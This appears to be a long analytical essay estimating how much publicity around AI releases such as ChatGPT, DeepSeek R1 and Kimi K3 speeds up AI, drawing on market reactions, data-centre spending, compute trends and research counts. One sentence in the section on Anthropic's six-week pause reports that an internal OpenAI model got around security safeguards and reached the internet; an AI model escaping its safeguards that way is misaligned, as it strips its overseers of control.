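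The evidence that publicity alone can have a large effect comes from a small-sample study of a newspaper strike and the share price of one biotechnology company, EntreMed. Nobody can randomise front pages or product launches, so the events that matter most are the hardest to study. Estimating the effect of ChatGPT's publicity therefore means extrapolating, either from cases like EntreMed, which suggest a large effect, or from tweets about ecology papers, which suggest none. EntreMed seems the closer comparison, because ChatGPT also moved investors with a technique that specialists already knew.

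None of these studies measures AI capabilities. A citation can be a polite mention in an introduction, and a company can adopt a method without citing anyone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a blog post instead of a paper, so citation counts would have missed nearly all of its effect. Share prices are more closely tied to AI funding, but a company still has to raise the money, spend it on computing power or staff, and get results.

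## Whether another event would soon have drawn the same attention

Nobody can observe the event that would have taken a release's place, so estimates of the substitution share, s, and the waiting time, W, always involve guesswork. Some of the best evidence comes from cases where a rival had nearly the same thing ready at nearly the same time. In those cases the idea would clearly have arrived soon anyway, and researchers can examine whether the attention would have too.

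### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of that year and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, puts the end of training in the summer, some three months before ChatGPT. Dario Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Such a race began after ChatGPT's launch, even though Anthropic had held Claude back.

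Anthropic had already built a similar product, Claude, so W was clearly about zero for the idea itself. But hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude, and there are two ways to interpret what would have happened if Anthropic had released it.

Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the start of the boom by only a few months. Amodei seems to see it this way. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said that Anthropic waited, someone else then released a chatbot, and "probably the world gained a few months".

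Starting a boom a few months later delays powerful AI by less than that. If the publicity speeds up the field by 2%, as in the running example, starting it 13 weeks later delays powerful AI by 0.26 weeks, or less than two days. Christiano's much rougher ratio of one half would make the delay 6.5 weeks. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting, and Perrigo put the likely cost in the billions of dollars.

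On the other reading, a Claude launch in August 2022 would not have started a boom. Anthropic had about 50 employees and was little more than a year old, while OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and was known to many people in technology for GPT-3. If so, Claude was never a substitute for ChatGPT, and its existence is almost no evidence about s.

There isn't much evidence for this second reading. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 without attracting comparable attention, but that was 15 weeks after ChatGPT and on the same day as GPT-4, when a new chatbot was no longer a novelty. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so it would have been hard to predict in August 2022 which chatbot would catch on.

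Later reporting suggests that the two companies' decisions were not independent. When OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI officials had earlier considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the full version of the story, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026).

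If that account is right, GPT-4 is a more plausible substitute. The main doubt was that only developers might have used it, but a chat assistant launched with GPT-4 would have combined the easy access that made ChatGPT popular with a stronger model. W would then have been about 15 weeks, with s fairly high. This argument is weaker than it sounds, though, because officials had only considered the March date, and a company without a close rival can easily postpone a launch.

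The rumour is also an example of an attention effect. It seems to have given OpenAI no new method. Some of its employees were already building a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, one of its founders, was working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI learned from the rumour that a competitor was close, and that was enough to bring the launch forward, perhaps by 15 weeks.

This makes Anthropic's restraint look a little more useful, even if the public would have ignored an early Claude. A public launch would have alerted OpenAI more reliably than a rumour did. If OpenAI had responded to a launch at the end of August as quickly as it did to the rumour in mid-November, ChatGPT would have come out in the middle of September, about 11 weeks before its actual release.

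A forum commenter went further and guessed, with a probability of about 30%, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. Reuters' sources broadly support the idea that Anthropic's work prompted the launch, but they described rumours rather than a demonstration and said that OpenAI already had similar projects. The sources were unnamed and spoke more than three years later, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

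Another participant in the same discussion ranked a company's options for a new model by how much they speed up AI. From least to most, they are building nothing, keeping the model completely secret, letting competitors find out about it, showing it off in public, and releasing it. Anthropic tried to keep its model secret, but competitors found out about it. An estimate of a release's effect should therefore compare it with what would realistically have happened without the release, which may include competitors hearing about the model.

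Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Anthropic held back without knowing whether anyone else would, and nobody else did. It then applied something like the replaceability discount to its own product, explaining in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That is sensible if what matters is how much excitement one more chatbot would add. But Reuters' account suggests that competitors were watching Anthropic as well as the public's reaction, and a company can add to a race without attracting much public attention.

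### Two reasoning models on one day

On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies presented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a hedge fund affiliate, released R1, and the start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5. OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that models could be trained to do this, but it hadn't explained how.

In *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), the model writes its reasoning from start to finish and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a small adjustment that favours shorter answers. The method doesn't score the steps in between. It also leaves out tree search, an established way to improve a model's reasoning that builds a tree of partial solutions, has another model score each branch, and extends the most promising ones.

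The Kimi Team suspected that scoring the steps would even do harm. A scorer that judges each step would penalise a mistake that the model later corrected on its way to the right answer. Rewarding only the final answer lets the model learn from making and correcting mistakes, which is valuable practice.

This kind of training depends on questions whose answers can't be guessed, since a lucky guess would earn the same reward as good reasoning. The Kimi Team removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. It also had a model guess the answer to each remaining question without reasoning, and dropped any question the model got right within eight attempts.

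DeepSeek's developers had also found that they didn't need tree search, as The Decoder's *Chinese OpenAI o1 challenger Kimi k1.5 now available as free web version* (2025) pointed out. But DeepSeek used a simpler form of reinforcement learning with rule-based feedback. It also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, whereas the Kimi Team first trained its model on a small set of worked examples of long reasoning.

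| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in training | No | No |
| Compared with OpenAI's o1 | About equal in mathematics and science | Slightly ahead in mathematics, mixed in coding |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Model weights | Free to download | Not released |
| Access | Paid access at about 1/27 of o1-preview's price, and free weights | Free website, open to everyone by 25 January |

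On a 2024 American mathematics competition, Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 and o1 scored 74.4. On one coding test, Kimi k1.5 scored 62.5 and o1 scored 67.2.

For the shared part of the method, the wait for a substitute (W) was zero days. Two teams reached it separately, so the field would still have had it if either had failed. This was probably not a coincidence, since the Kimi Team cited OpenAI's work in explaining why it trained with reinforcement learning, and the release of o1 had shown other labs that the problem was worth working on. Merton argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once enough researchers focus on the problem, and here o1 drew most of that attention.

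The publicity was far less evenly divided. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) counted posts about five families of AI models by members of AI-related and academic communities on the social network Bluesky between January 2025 and August 2026. The launch of R1 produced the highest peak in posts, above any for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Kimi wasn't one of the five families, so the study doesn't show how far behind it was. The researchers chose R1 for closer study because so many different groups had started discussing it at nearly the same time.

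Investors also reacted to R1. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17.0% of its value between the market close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*). The drop isn't evidence that AI development sped up, and money may even have left the industry for a while.

### A month-old number

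R1 had been available for four full trading days in New York before that Monday. DeepSeek had published the most alarming number, the roughly $5.6 million cost of training R1's base model, even earlier, in a technical report on 27 December 2024. Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $79 million and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at about $192 million. Anybody who followed the industry could have worked out in December that a Chinese company was claiming to train a strong model for less than a tenth of what its competitors spent.

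Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for usage figures and outside analyses of R1 to circulate. If that's right, the fall in Nvidia's shares was partly an attention effect in Bostrom's sense, since it happened when people noticed a fact that was already public.

R1 did give investors new information, though. In December they knew that DeepSeek could build a cheap general model. In January they learned that it could turn that model into one that roughly matched o1, and that many people were using the new model. Some of the 17% fall was a reaction to this news, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

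DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure was also less reliable than the headlines suggested. It left out earlier research and failed experiments, and most of the figures came from DeepSeek itself and were later doubted by analysts. An event can draw a lot of attention because of a number that experts would have qualified if asked. A later substitute event might come with better-checked numbers and draw less attention.

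Moonshot's k1.5 would probably not have caused the same reaction if DeepSeek had released nothing. Moonshot didn't publish the model's weights, so outsiders couldn't download it and check the claims. It also had no startling cost figure to catch chip investors' attention. Its website was open to everyone by 25 January, in the middle of the days when prices moved, yet investors seem to have taken little notice. If k1.5 is the only replacement considered, it would have supplied the same idea on the same day but drawn almost none of the attention.

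Alibaba released its open model Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, 14 weeks after R1, and Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all released open models before the end of October. None of these releases moved share prices as R1 had. This could mean that R1 was unusual and that W was long. It could equally mean that investors had already learned from R1 that Chinese labs could build good models cheaply, so the later releases did not surprise them. Without R1, Qwen3 might have caused the shock instead.

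### The next Chinese shock

Moonshot made headlines of its own on 16 July 2026, when it released Kimi K3, a much larger model. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked K3 third on its overall index. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the days around this release with the days when R1 shook the markets.

| Change in price | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
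|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost identical amounts after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. The losses after R1 hit the firms that supply computing power, while the worst losses after K3 were at two other Chinese AI labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

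Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the releases. DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview and reported very low training costs. If its claims were true, the world might need fewer chips than investors had assumed. Moonshot made no such claim, and charged about half as much for K3 as OpenAI charged for its leading model. K3 also used many more words than other models to reach an answer, so a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run on it than on OpenAI's model. Investors learned that there was one more good supplier at roughly the existing price, which was bad news for labs selling similar models but less important for Nvidia.

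The table doesn't give a reliable value for s. Using K3 to estimate how much of R1's effect a second Chinese success could reproduce gives 27% (4.6/17.0) for Nvidia's shares, 64% for the chip index and 100% for the S&P 500, and the spread is a reason to distrust all three. A substitute event may reproduce nearly all of the headlines and still lead investors to move their money differently, so s has to refer to a particular effect, such as investment in chips or the number of companies trying to build frontier models. Estimates of s from search traffic or newspaper coverage will usually be too high.

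Taboga also cautions that his figures aren't estimates of what the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, semiconductor shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have pushed prices up as well as down, so he doesn't treat the falls even as upper limits on the releases' effects. His choice of days partly reflects his judgement, and the window for K3 covers two trading days while R1's covers one. The match between the S&P 500 figures could easily be luck. The contrast between Nvidia and the Chinese labs is harder to explain by luck, because a general fall in chip shares should have hurt Nvidia more than Zhipu.

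K3 also came out 18 months after R1. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 had since seen demand for its chips keep growing, which may have made them calmer the second time. The comparison can't show what effect K3 would have had if it had come first.

In the days after K3's release, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because more people wanted to use the model than the company's computers could serve. Anthropic in 2022 was much smaller than Moonshot in 2026, so if its chatbot had gone viral, it might have had to turn most users away. This is the best argument that an early Claude launch would have had less effect than ChatGPT's.

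Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 and went to the top of the same ranking. Some commentators think that American labs keep finished models in reserve to answer competitors' releases, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. If they do, a lab that holds back a striking model can expect another lab to release one within days or weeks, and W is very short. But a finished model is a substitute only if its owner would have released it, and Anthropic had one in 2022 that it held back.

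### Sputnik

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched its own, Explorer 1, 17 weeks later, on 31 January 1958. The gap between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was similar, at 15 weeks.

The American and Soviet governments had both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that began in July 1957. In September 1956 the American army's rocket team, under Wernher von Braun, flew a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if it had carried a working final stage. But the Eisenhower administration had given the job to a navy project, Vanguard, whose first attempt blew up on the launch pad in December 1957.

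Americans were shocked because the Soviet Union reached orbit first. If von Braun's team had been allowed to try in 1956, Americans would have celebrated, and a Soviet satellite a year later would have been the second one. Explorer 1 therefore wasn't a substitute for Sputnik's effect, because no American launch could have frightened Americans into spending more on science. Although the waiting time for the technology was 17 weeks, s for this rival was close to zero.

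A second Soviet success might have drawn the same attention. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms to Explorer 1's 14, and in November 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite of about 500 kilograms with a dog on board. Americans who worried about missiles had reason to be alarmed by rockets that could lift so much. But they had already been told of such a rocket that August, when the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. Sputnik went up on a version of the same rocket. The missile test caused much less alarm in the West than the satellite did, just as DeepSeek's report on its training costs caused less alarm in December than R1 did in January.

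Historians agree that the reaction to Sputnik was large but disagree about how reasonable it was. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), thought Eisenhower was largely right to stay calm about the military danger but failed to persuade the public. Walter McDougall, in *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), treated Sputnik as the event that led Americans to accept the government directing technological change on a large scale.

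The American response to Sputnik continued after the United States had put its own satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit. The Defense Department set up its Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958, Congress passed a large programme of spending on science and language teaching in September, and NASA opened in October. Supporters of federal money for schools had campaigned without success for years. Some of this spending would therefore have come later anyway, but it isn't obvious when they would have won without Sputnik.

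Sputnik is a better comparison for R1 than for ChatGPT, because R1's Chinese origin was a large part of the news. A cheap reasoning model from a Californian company might have worried Nvidia's shareholders without alarming policymakers in Washington. ChatGPT's most likely substitutes came from OpenAI or other American companies, and investors had little reason to care which was first.

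## Whether a burst of attention speeds up AI for long

Publicity speeds up AI only through several steps, and its effect can weaken at each one. People notice a release, and executives and investors decide to respond. Companies then move money and staff into AI and buy chips and data centres, which researchers use to train better models.

| Step | What can absorb the effect |
|---|---|
| People notice a release | Those who control the money already knew, or would soon have noticed something else |
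| Rivals and investors decide to act | They already had similar plans, or they change their minds later |
| Companies move money and staff | The money and staff come from other AI projects |
| Companies buy chips and build data centres | Suppliers can't produce more, so prices rise instead |
| Researchers train better models | The new chips go to serving customers, or the labs would have got enough computing power anyway |

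### The first ten weeks after ChatGPT

Rivals responded quickly to ChatGPT's launch. Google's managers declared an internal "code red" in December 2022, and Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, ten weeks after the launch. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that ran on an OpenAI model.

Neither product needed much new research. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had shown in 2021 but mostly kept private, and Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner. In those ten weeks, publicity changed how companies used the models they had but had not yet led to better ones.

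Some of the effort came from inside the companies. In January 2023 Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts, days before it confirmed its new investment in OpenAI, and Google's parent company announced 12,000. Moving an engineer from advertising to AI adds one person to AI work, just as hiring one does, but moving an engineer who already worked on AI does not. When Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, it assigned more people to one line of models without adding any researchers.

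### Spending on data centres

Building data centres takes much longer than announcing them. Capital expenditure is a company's spending on things that last for years. At the large cloud companies, most of it now goes into data centres and the chips inside them. The growth rates below come from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on Platformonomics, a blog by Charles Fitzgerald that has tracked this spending for a decade.

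| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% |
| Google | Roughly flat | +63% | +74% |
| Meta | Fell | +40% | +84% |
| AWS (Amazon's cloud business) | Fell | About doubled | +81% |

Of the four companies, only Microsoft spent much more in the first year after ChatGPT. Google took more than a year to speed up construction noticeably, despite its code red. The four spent $155 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2024 (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2025), then $416 billion in 2025. After a third quarter in which they spent more than $210 billion, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion.

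Spending clearly rose above its earlier trend, but not until 2024. The delay may only reflect construction time. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for about a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Part of the 2024 rise was also a recovery at Amazon, which had cut its spending for two years after overbuilding during the pandemic.

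The delay also makes it hard to know what the companies were reacting to. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT launched "and AI fever took hold". But Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* measures from GPT-4's release, and finds that spending by these four companies and Oracle has grown 70% a year since then. The argument about replaceability is largely about the 15 weeks between the two launches, which is too short a gap for annual totals to separate them.

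Suppose ChatGPT did nothing except start the boom 15 weeks early. Spending that grows 70% a year grows about 17% in 15 weeks, so at any given time companies would be spending about 17% more than they otherwise would. For 2026 that comes to about $100 billion, ten times what Habryka estimated for ChatGPT, and the amount would keep growing every year. The industry would still be only 15 weeks ahead, so even a huge amount of extra spending is compatible with ChatGPT having only moved the boom earlier.

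Customer spending on AI could also explain the boom, with little need for publicity. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* estimated that generative AI was bringing the large cloud companies an extra $50 billion of revenue a quarter by mid-2025. Companies earning that much have a reason to keep building after the headlines stop. This makes a lasting boost more likely, but it also makes ChatGPT look more replaceable, because customers who found one chatbot useful would probably have found the next one useful too.

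The companies' purchases will last for years. Google told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40 years.

The decisions are less stable. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its construction, gave up gigawatts of leases and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that forecast a quarter later. Fitzgerald doesn't know why, though Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time.

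### Computing power at the frontier

If publicity sped up AI by bringing in money, the money should have reached the companies training the most capable models. Chip sales did jump in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sixfold growth would have taken nearly two years, so 2023 contained about one extra year of growth. Epoch AI links the surge to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but also to Nvidia's H100 chip, announced eight months before ChatGPT came out.

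The computing power used to train frontier language models shows no matching jump. Epoch AI describes its growth since 2020 with a single rate, about fivefold a year.

If spending sped up but frontier training didn't, that would favour a heavy discount, because it would mean the leading labs got about as much computing power as they would have got anyway. The extra money would have gone to serving customers, to companies behind the frontier, or into suppliers' profits. Some of it clearly did. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier labs. The performance per dollar of AI chips was also nearly flat until mid-2024, so in the first year and a half of the boom companies bought more chips, but at not much better value.

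Production limits can also reduce the effect of extra spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. When factories are at full capacity, a company that orders more chips mostly takes them from another buyer.

Measured AI progress did speed up, but only 22 months after ChatGPT, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. The speedup followed a new training method. Publicity may have helped to pay for the research behind that method, though OpenAI would have had good reasons to try it anyway.

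An effect of the size in dispute would hardly show in the training data, so this evidence is weaker than it looks against the view that ChatGPT's publicity had a large effect. At fivefold growth a year, shifting the whole series earlier by the 8–16 weeks Habryka estimates would mean that models used 28–64% more computing power than they otherwise would have. That increase would be easy to miss in a series that has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

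The trend line might also have bent downwards without ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. GPT-4's computing cost an estimated $79 million, so at that rate a successor three years later would cost $3.4 billion. Microsoft might have paid that for a lab with few customers, but investors are much easier to persuade once they have seen a hit product. If publicity kept the money coming, its effect would be to keep the trend going as before, with no visible break.

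A trend break at the right moment would be weak evidence too. Spending rose in 2024 after a new generation of chips, GPT-4, several rival chatbots and two lean years at Amazon, and we can't observe what it would have been without ChatGPT. We can use these series to rule out a very large jump in frontier training caused by ChatGPT, but not to distinguish a delay of two days from one of two months.

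Total spending and the frontier are likely to become more closely linked. Labs have kept up their fivefold growth partly by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the increase since 2018. Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest sensible training run, about nine months, by around 2027. They have also taken a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. Once they reach both limits, frontier training could grow only about as fast as chip production. Publicity that leads to a new chip factory could then affect the best models more directly than it did in 2023.

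### Where researchers went

Researchers' attention is easier to count. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used software to extract key phrases from the titles and author keywords of 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025.

| Year | All papers | Papers with "language model" as a key phrase | Share |
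|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Under 4% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% |

Much of the rise in 2023 probably reflects interest that existed before ChatGPT, because most of the five conferences gave authors little or no time to react to it. ICLR and CVPR closed submissions for 2023 before ChatGPT came out, and ACL and ICML closed in January, less than two months after its release. Only NeurIPS, which closed in May, gave authors much time. Any large effect of ChatGPT would have to be in the rise from 944 to 3,720.

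Research on an AI topic can also grow quickly without a product launch that large. Papers on diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban trace this growth to a technical paper from 2020, though popular image generators in 2022 must have helped. The number of papers on reinforcement learning grew steadily over the same years.

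Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge, using four signs in earlier publication counts. Of the topics their method flagged, 27% went on to surge, twice the 13.5% expected from random picks. Surges are hard to predict from publication counts, so it is also hard to say whether the one in language models was already on its way.

The new interest doesn't seem to have reduced work on other subjects overall. Papers without the phrase nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Some older topics did stall, such as machine translation, which peaked at ACL in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Part of the increase in papers with the phrase may be relabelling, since an author who would once have written about "text generation" now has a good reason to put "language model" in the title. The number of papers is also only loosely connected to what the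 best models can do, because the leading companies don't publish much of their most valuable work.

Khanbayov and Kurban don't claim that any event caused these changes. Their counts are good evidence that the interest lasted at least three years, far longer than a surge in Google searches, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT's publicity created it.

### Chip demand after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is a useful test because the publicity frightened investors in chip companies instead of encouraging them. If investors' mood controlled spending for long, chip orders should have fallen.

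Taboga points out that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. The four large cloud companies increased their capital spending by 62% in the year before R1's release and by 66% in the year after it.

Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper AI likewise led people to use more of it. Between January 2025 and July 2026, weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, grew from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process). The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold.

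This account is plausible, but the figures would look the same if R1 had made no difference. Reasoning models and AI agents use far more tokens per task, and companies were developing both before R1. Fear may also have reduced some orders while lower prices increased others. The episode does show that a violent reaction in the first week was a poor guide to spending a year later.

R1 may have had a longer-lasting effect on American companies, which Taboga describes as answering Chinese competition with models that anyone can download. One of his examples, Google's Gemma, first came out almost a year before R1, so it can't have begun as a response to R1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS is a better example, because OpenAI hadn't released a language model this way since GPT-2 in 2019. But even in that case, R1 probably brought forward a decision that pressure from other open models would eventually have forced.

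### Six weeks at one company

Anthropic's six-week training delay gives a rough idea of how much one company's pace matters. Lifland expected it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

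Both can be right, because six weeks may be half of a company's lead over its nearest rival and still hardly change when somebody first builds a dangerous model. In the meantime, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, as Gould and Bostock point out about waiting periods.

The same reasoning probably applies to publicity. If it lets one leading lab start a training run six weeks sooner, the field may gain only a few days. To speed up the field by several weeks, publicity would have to spur many companies at once or create the kind of new competitor Habryka worried about.

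Lifland's estimate of two to three days covers only the direct effect of the six-week pause. The announcement's effect on other companies could be larger. Lifland also estimated that the 60–90-day waiting period Amodei proposed would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. If Anthropic's example raised the chance of that rule by only five percentage points, the expected delay would be 0.05 × 60 = 3 days, as much as the six-week pause achieves directly.

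There is little evidence yet that Anthropic's example influenced anyone else. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the same day Amodei published his. But OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, so Anthropic's November announcement can't have caused that delay. Researchers and industry leaders had been calling for slower development for months, and each company may have been responding to the same pressure.

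Amodei describes how one company's example can spread through hiring. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises this but worries that candidates might name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the other companies. It also points out that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while it sets an example, and that rivals copy the racing too.

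### Whether a chart can still move money

AI already attracts enormous investment, so the attention that safety publications draw may now have less effect. METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can do is a good test of this, because it can speed up AI almost only through the attention it gets.

The chart does change informed people's minds. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, meaning when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of their main reasons was a faster METR trend. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four months, not every five and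 a half.

The case is weaker for investors. The Star reported that Wall Street was obsessed with the chart, which shows that investors looked at it but not that any of them spent more because of it. According to the same forecast update, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. An investor who had never seen METR's chart could have been about as optimistic based on that revenue, so the substitution share for the chart is probably high.

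Even if a burst of attention brought in billions of dollars, it would now speed up AI very little. Habryka's $10 billion, 2–5% of his total for 2023, is only 1.4% of what four companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. Their spending is rising about 75% a year, so an extra 1.4% equals roughly nine days' growth, and AI would arrive sooner by less than that.

Extra money also buys less when supplies are short. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, not because it wanted less. According to an informal estimate described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the world's capacity to serve AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In such a market, another investor mainly pushes up prices, at least until suppliers build more factories.

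Publicity is more likely to matter through the companies' finances. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Companies that can no longer pay for everything themselves depend more on lenders and shareholders, whose confidence can change quickly. So far lenders have been eager. When Google recently issued a 100-year bond, investors ordered ten times the amount on offer.

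When most investors are already convinced, they might learn much more from a discouraging chart than from another encouraging one. If METR reported that its trend had stopped, lenders who had been counting on it could hold back money that companies now need, and this could affect spending more than the rising trend has. Chip demand recovered after R1, which is a reason to expect even this effect to fade, unless the bad news turned out to be true.

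## Whether attention also helps safety

AI releases attract the attention of regulators, legislators and students choosing a career, as well as investors and rival companies. Some of these people respond by trying to make AI safer, and an estimate of what the publicity did should treat their response the same way it treats investment, either counting everything ChatGPT prompted or subtracting what would have happened later anyway. Anyone who discounts the investment because GPT-4 would soon have attracted it should therefore ask whether GPT-4 would also have alarmed regulators.

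This symmetry requirement applies to the method, so the results for harm and benefit can differ. Suppose GPT-4, arriving 15 weeks later, would have reproduced 80% of the investors' response to ChatGPT and 95% of the regulators' response. Over five years, the formula for attention attributes about 25% of the harm and 10% of the benefit to ChatGPT. Using two substitution shares is fine if there is evidence for each. But a company breaks the requirement if it excuses its launch because a rival was about to do the same, then takes full credit for the public debate that followed. A critic also breaks it by blaming the company fully for the launch while discounting its credit for the debate.

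In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks Anthropic's example influences other companies more when Anthropic is ahead, but he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes the company's record justifies the strategy, though he does not quantify either effect.

### The warnings of 2023

Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei's company had held back its own chatbot in 2022. In July 2023 he told senators that AI systems capable of large-scale destruction could exist as early as 2025.

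By then, researchers had publicly raised concerns about AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in early May to warn about the technology. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November.

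ChatGPT probably deserves less credit for all this than the order of events suggests. The pause letter came out 16 weeks after ChatGPT but only eight days after GPT-4, and it asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Many of the same warnings would probably have followed GPT-4 even without ChatGPT. But politicians and journalists had spent those 16 weeks trying a chatbot for themselves, which must have made the warnings easier to believe.

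The value of an early warning also depends on what people could do with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. If he is right, 15 extra weeks of concern in 2023 helped alignment researchers much less than 15 weeks would now. The argument is weaker for governments, which need time to hire experts and write rules whatever the current models can do.

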